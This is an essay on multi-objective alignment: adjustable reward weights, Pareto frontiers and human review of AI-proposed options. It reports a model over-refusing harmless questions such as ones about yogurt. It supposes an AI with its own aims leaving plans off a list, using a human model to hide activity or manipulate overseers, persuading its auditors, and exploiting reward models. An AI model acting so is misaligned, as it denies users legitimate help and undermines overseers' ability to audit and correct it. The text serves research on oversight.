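Equal steps in the weights rarely produce equal steps in behavior. In the invented transit example, as the council raises the value of a minute from zero to £600 million, plan D is best over three quarters of the range and plan B over only about 2 percent. Someone turning a dial marked in pounds per minute would see no change over most of its range and could easily skip B.

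Jiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how fast the results move along the frontier. If $v(w)$ is that speed at weight $w$, then

$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 v(u)\,du}$$

is the fraction of the frontier's length covered by the time the weight reaches $w$. To get evenly spaced results, the developer picks the weights at which $\Phi$ equals 0, 1/5, 2/5 and so on. The speed isn't known in advance, so their method starts with evenly spaced weights, measures the gaps between the results, adjusts the weights and repeats. On the Reddit task, this reduced the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9 and raised the hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03. A developer could also use $\Phi$ to relabel the dial.

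He and colleagues tested their model on weights not used in training and found no obvious loss of quality. However, the training weights were only 0.1 apart, so every new setting was within 0.05 of one used in training. Some settings may also be redundant. When LambdaMix rewrote comments to hide personal details, five of the 11 settings on Qwen3.6-27B produced identical average scores.

### What the scores leave in the model's hands

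The user sets the weights, but the reward models determine what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. These are models of human judgment, and they remain in the system even when the user does the weighing. Someone who puts 80 percent of the weight on harmlessness gets more of whatever the harmlessness reward model learned from its annotators' choices.

Sometimes this is not what anyone wants. Lee and colleagues found that, after training on one popular dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused to answer questions about topics such as the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals well, although a second harmlessness model scored them badly. The fault affected every method they compared, and changing the weights could not fix it. *MATO* also reports that trained methods were more prone to exploiting weaknesses in reward models without producing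 meaningful answers.

A system can measure some objectives without a reward model to predict what people will approve of. A program can count words to measure brevity, and Karouzos and Aletras checked math answers and formatting directly. Writing a rule to measure harmlessness is much harder.

The percentages also have no fixed meaning. If a developer doubled the scale of the harmlessness score and changed nothing else, a setting of 80 percent would do what 89 percent did before. The same problem misled Monat's car buyer, but here users can't see the scale. LambdaMix rescales the scores within each group of answers, so their original units no longer matter, but the rate at which a setting trades one score for another then varies from one request to the next.

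### When the situation changes the objectives

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that the harder problem is deciding which objectives apply. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a medical file. The assistant should give the summary if the person is the patient, but ask for proof of consent if the person is a stranger. If the scores reflect only the words of the request and the reply, each reply gets the same scores in both cases. Any weighted sum therefore ranks the two replies the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

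Zhou and colleagues prove this in general, but they acknowledge that weights can work once the scores include the missing fact, which here is who is asking. Part of the objection doesn't apply to a reward model that takes the whole conversation as input, but many relevant facts never appear in a conversation.

They also argue that some objectives should sometimes be constraints. A useful answer does not make a privacy violation acceptable, but a weighted sum lets usefulness offset the violation. In an example prompt from Lee and colleagues, the user asks for 80 percent harmlessness and then for help making a bomb. No setting should produce instructions, and a developer can't ensure that just by raising a weight.

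Zhou and colleagues want the system to work out which objectives are active, which of them are constraints and whose interests count before it weighs anything. It could then also ask a question, refuse or pass the request to a person. They offer a framework for this but no trained system. The framework would solve the problem of the medical file, but the system would be doing part of the problem formulation itself on every request, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to keep judgment with people.

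### Who sets the balance

Even with adjustable weights, the developer still chooses the objectives, the annotators and the range of settings. An operator (a company that builds a product on the model) could fix the weights for its customers or narrow the range, and users would choose within whatever remains. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could turn harmlessness down to get harmful answers, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary.

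According to He and colleagues, developers of existing models set the preferences in advance, and users have limited ways to adjust them. People can ask in words for a shorter or blunter answer, but when Lee and colleagues gave percentages to a model without the special training, its answers barely changed. A model trained on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. Their base model is old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

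There is little evidence that users want numerical weights or could set them well. He and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people want more empathy in some situations and more efficiency in others, but they tested their model with reward models and say that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues and Karouzos and Aletras also relied on automatic scores. In the experiments on stated weights, people struggled even with familiar attributes such as price, which gives some reason to doubt that users could set weights well. He and colleagues suggest translating ordinary language into weights, but ParetoChat's trouble with a request to minimize delays shows that a translator can misunderstand what the user wants.

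Showing people finished answers would probably work better. Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, bears and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. Someone can pick one of these answers without knowing what 50 percent means, though the marketing example suggests that the same setting may not suit the next question.

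## What the arrangement does for AI safety

Someone who picks among finished answers is also checking the system that produced them. The value of that check depends on what the system knows about the person. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues that a design's appeal to people is stronger evidence of its quality if the system that produced it never learned what appeals to people.

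### Approval as evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers asking a very capable AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. The engineers first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then from stranger ones. Each time it returns a sensible-looking design, with metrics and arguments to support it. The engineers must then decide whether to run it for the real city and build the result.

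People have limited time and information, so their judgment of a design can differ from what they would want on reflection. A model of people usually captures their judgment rather than their reflective preferences. If a system uses such a model to search for designs, it may find ones that exploit gaps in that judgment, and reviewers may not notice because they have the same gaps.

Suppose that a share $g$ of the designs a system submits are good, that reviewers approve all of these, and that they also approve a share $f$ of the bad ones. Then

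$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{g}{g + f(1-g)}.$$

In a hypothetical example, half of the designs are good, and reviewers approve all of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 91 percent chance of being good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, so that 80 percent of its bad designs pass, the chance falls to 56 percent. Approval can therefore become much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewers work just as carefully.

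Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. They compare it to a student studying old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Removing the human model doesn't completely solve the problem. If reviewers reject a flawed design, the engineers will change the system and try again, and a bad design may eventually pass. If each bad design has a 10 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only once per audit, while a system with a human model can apply it throughout the search.

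### Bugs and the difficulty of doing without human models

The other main argument concerns mistakes in building the system. If a bug reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles fails at puzzles, but a system whose objective is a detailed model of what people value may work against those values. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system predict what its overseers will overlook, and so hide its activity or manipulate them. If a system protects what people value, outsiders can also try to extract concessions from it by threatening those things.

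Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid. The main difficulty is specifying tasks, because people usually leave out things they care about when they write a task down explicitly. This is one reason researchers want systems to learn preferences instead. Without a human model, somebody has to turn a useful task into a precise one that doesn't depend on knowledge of people. Even then, the task contains some information about the people who set it. Systems that model people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because doing so is only worthwhile if it is done very well.

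### What a frontier removes and what it leaves

A Pareto frontier makes specification easier because nobody has to tell the software how much a minute is worth. In the invented example, the software needs the objectives and a way to measure them to find plans A to E, but not learned preferences for the final weighing. So when the council finds D attractive, it isn't because the software selected D to please the council.

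Showing people the frontier also makes some bugs easier to see. If the software maximized journey time by mistake, plan A would dominate all the others because it is the cheapest and slowest, and the council would receive only that plan. A system that chose and acted by itself might build A before anyone noticed the mistake.

These advantages disappear if the system learns preferences from people's comparisons or relies on learned reward models. They also shrink if a language model designs the options, because language models learn from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text and video to make systems more likely to model humans. A city that wants an independent audit would do better to use an ordinary solver for the search.

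Even an ordinary solver receives some information about people. The list of objectives shows what the council will look at, and therefore what it may miss. Estimating mean journey time also requires a model that predicts how passengers will travel. That model is probably much less useful for misleading the council than a model of the councillors themselves would be.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to badly specified objectives and to information that the AI system has but the people it serves lack. Presenting a frontier can leave both problems in place, because the council may have chosen poor measures and doesn't see the options that the computer left out.

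### Errors at every point of the frontier

Every option on a frontier can have the worst level of an objective that was left out, as the theorem on omitted attributes showed. Errors in the included measures can also affect every option.

Suppose the computer compares 1,000 routes that cost the same and would all take 35 minutes. The traffic model's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of one minute. On average, the route that looks fastest will have an estimate of about 31.8 minutes. A more powerful search makes this error larger. With a million routes, the estimate drops to about 30.1 minutes. The same thing happens at every other cost, so the whole frontier looks better than it is, and choosing a different point doesn't avoid the error.

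Some errors are systematic, and a search can learn to exploit them. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that design molecules, warns that an agent may find molecules that score well but are toxic, unstable or hard to make. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a materials science system that learned to propose single-element structures, which earned high rewards without being better materials. The researchers stopped this by adding a penalty for such structures.

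The city can protect itself by asking another team to estimate the journey times with its own traffic model. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second estimate for the route that seemed to take 31.8 minutes will be about 35 minutes. Separate scores make this check easier because each one refers to something other people can measure.

But the second model has to be independent. In the crystal study, the reward and the benchmark shared components, and the researchers warn that this makes the measured gain partly circular. Only a separate physics calculation played no part in any reward. A model also gradually loses its independence when it is used repeatedly to select results. If the city keeps searching until a route scores well on both traffic models, it is optimizing for the second model too.

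### Influence through the list

A list of plans can steer the choice even when all its scores are accurate. As the comparison of short lists showed, a council that sees only A and E may miss the plan it would choose from the full list. The council couldn't tell from the shorter list that any plans had been left out.

A contractor who prefers expensive projects could cause this omission deliberately, and so could an AI system with its own aims. Either would need a rough idea of the council's preferences to choose which plans to leave out, so building the AI system without models of humans offers some protection, though not against a system that presents only one plan.

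Lists of options can also steer people without anyone intending it. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people who made unusual choices were generally no more likely than others to receive unusual sets of options from their AI agents.

The order and description of the options also matter, though perhaps not equally. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored.

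| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot persuaded while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

Listing the books first didn't change the share significantly compared with the search engine, but persuasion more than doubled it. The warning and labels didn't reduce it significantly. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6 percent of people reported noticing any bias. Choosing an e-book matters far less than choosing a metro line, and councillors would probably read more carefully. But they might not think to question a well-written description of a plan if all its numbers are correct.

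A system can also steer people by what it leaves out of a description. It might mention demolished homes for plan D but not for plan E. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that shows people only some of the facts. The paper finds that the best selection depends on whether people take the facts at face value or also ask why the algorithm chose them, and that a selection designed for the second group can confuse the first. Showing every objective for every plan avoids this problem, at least when there are few objectives.

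### When the system argues for an option

People may also ask the system to explain the options, which gives it much more room to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them.

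The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered little, because listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

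This is a serious problem for an independent audit. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. They also found that the persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again, a median of ten months later. The effect would fade too late for a council that votes within a week and then builds the line.

The participants were recruited online and had no staff to check the claims for them. A council's staff can compare an explanation with verified scores. The council could also limit explanations to a few sentences, or have people who didn't build the system write them. The experiments suggest that limiting length and speed would help, though nobody has tested this on people choosing from a frontier.

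### Checking the scores and checking for omissions

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research suggesting that people rely too much on AI partly because they weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it. So it matters which claims about a list are easy to verify.

The council can verify a plan's stated scores fairly easily by having someone measure that plan again, but it is much harder to verify that the computer withheld nothing better. The council could invite engineers and residents to submit rival plans, since one better plan would be enough to prove an omission. But failing to find one proves little when there are $2^{509}$ possible plans, as there are for the Amazon dams.

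Some search methods have been proven to find the whole frontier. One is the epsilon-constraint method, which sets each new cap on cost a fixed step below the cost of the last plan found. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) proves that, for two objectives, this method finds every option on the frontier if the step is no larger than the smallest gap between options. In the invented example, the smallest gap in cost is £300 million, between C and D. With a step of £400 million, the search would miss C, because the cap after D would be £3 billion and C costs more than that.

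Engineers rarely know the smallest gap in advance, but if every cost is a whole number of millions, a step of £1 million is small enough. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025) describes a software package that guarantees a complete set only when the objectives take whole-number values and the step is 1.

| Search method | Does it guarantee the whole frontier? |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sums | No, they miss options where the frontier has dents |
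| Evolutionary search | No |
| Caps at fixed, widely spaced values | No, they can miss options between the values |
| Caps with a small enough step | Yes, if every run finds the true optimum |
| River method for dams, without rounding | Yes |
| Branch and bound with a tolerance | No, only that no option beats a returned one by more than the tolerance on every objective |

*A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2024) provides the last guarantee. Its algorithm repeatedly divides the range of options and discards the parts that cannot contain a good one.

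Complete methods are practical mainly for small problems with few objectives. *The Bi-objective Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (2025) proves that its method is complete for a two-objective problem of scheduling shared electric vehicles. *An semidefinite programming-based ε-constraint method for the bi-objective single-row facility layout problem* (2026) also handles only two objectives, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *A multi-objective mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) uses a complete method for small cases but only 11 evenly spaced caps for larger ones.

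A proof about a method also doesn't show that a particular computer ran it correctly. The software could contain a bug, or its owner could delete a plan afterwards. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, address this with certificates that another program can check:

1. The solver finds an option and records it.
2. It adds a rule that excludes this option and every option that it equals or beats on all objectives. After finding D, for instance, the rule would demand a cost below £3.4 billion or a journey below 33 minutes, which excludes F.
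3. It repeats this until no option satisfies all the rules, and records a proof that none is left.
4. A separate program checks the proof.

The council then has to trust only the checker and the statement of the problem, not the solver. Jabs and colleagues believe their work is the first to produce such proofs for optimization with several objectives. Recording the proof increased running time by an average of 14 to 29 percent, depending on the method.

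The certificate has two limits. It applies only to problems where every choice is yes-or-no and every objective is a weighted sum of those choices, so it wouldn't cover a detailed traffic simulation. It also guarantees only one option for each combination of scores. If homes weren't an objective, two routes could have the same cost and journey time even though one demolished 40 homes and the other 500. A list with either route alone would pass.

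If someone shortens a certified frontier, the council also needs a way to check what was left out. The simplest way is to publish the full frontier and the shortening rule so that others can repeat the selection.

### The case for several objectives in alignment

Some researchers support multi-objective designs for reasons that have little to do with avoiding human models. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues observe in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all require the AI to consider several factors that may conflict.

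In 2021, Richard Sutton and three colleagues argued that maximizing a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. One of their examples was an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and might learn to build a company or persuade people to help. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply from Vamplew and others, points out that this example closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

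The reply proposes a cycle in which a system computes the best policies for many different tradeoffs, an overseer selects one, and later reviews can change the selection. If the policy strikes the wrong balance, the overseer can pick another without retraining the system. If the system's predictions were wrong, it needs more training, and if people discover a new objective, they have to change the system itself. A single score would make it harder to tell which of these problems had occurred.

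The overseer in this proposal may be a person, the AI system itself or another AI system. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that watches how its user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologizes, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to another policy on the frontier. This may make the agent more helpful, but it requires the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about.

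*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a shift in alignment research from maximizing one score to finding the Pareto set. But one of the methods it cites uses a formula to keep safety above a threshold, so a multi-objective system may still leave people no tradeoffs to decide.

The number of objectives is another obstacle. According to Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 paper, most of this research handles only two to four, but a system based on the basic human values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz would need ten.

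### Decisions that come too fast or too often

People can't study a frontier each time an AI agent acts, the way a council can spend months on a metro line. They can instead choose a policy in advance, as with the rules for allocating livers. But Vamplew and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that consulting or voting on policies takes time too.

A policy can also encounter situations that nobody considered when choosing it. *Scalar reward is not enough* gives the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person or shut down safely, but if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review. Reviewing decisions afterwards is reasonable when people can correct a mistake, but it gives them no control over a single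 irreversible action.

Asking a person also works only if the system recognizes when to ask. Wang argues that failing to recognize hard choices makes AI agents untrustworthy and unreliable.

When decisions come often but not too fast, a system can shorten the list of options at every step. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent scored every possible action, and the player could choose only from those that scored close to the best. Players with these lists did about 30 percent better than players without them, and over 2 percent better than the AI agent alone.

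Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and the players' choices added a little more. The lists also came from a single score for one agreed goal, so the experiment didn't test whether people can weigh conflicting goals at that pace. Players could see the actions the system had ruled out but couldn't take them, even when the agent had scored an action wrongly. Such a mistake lost players some points in the game, but the people in charge at a real fire would need a way to override the list.
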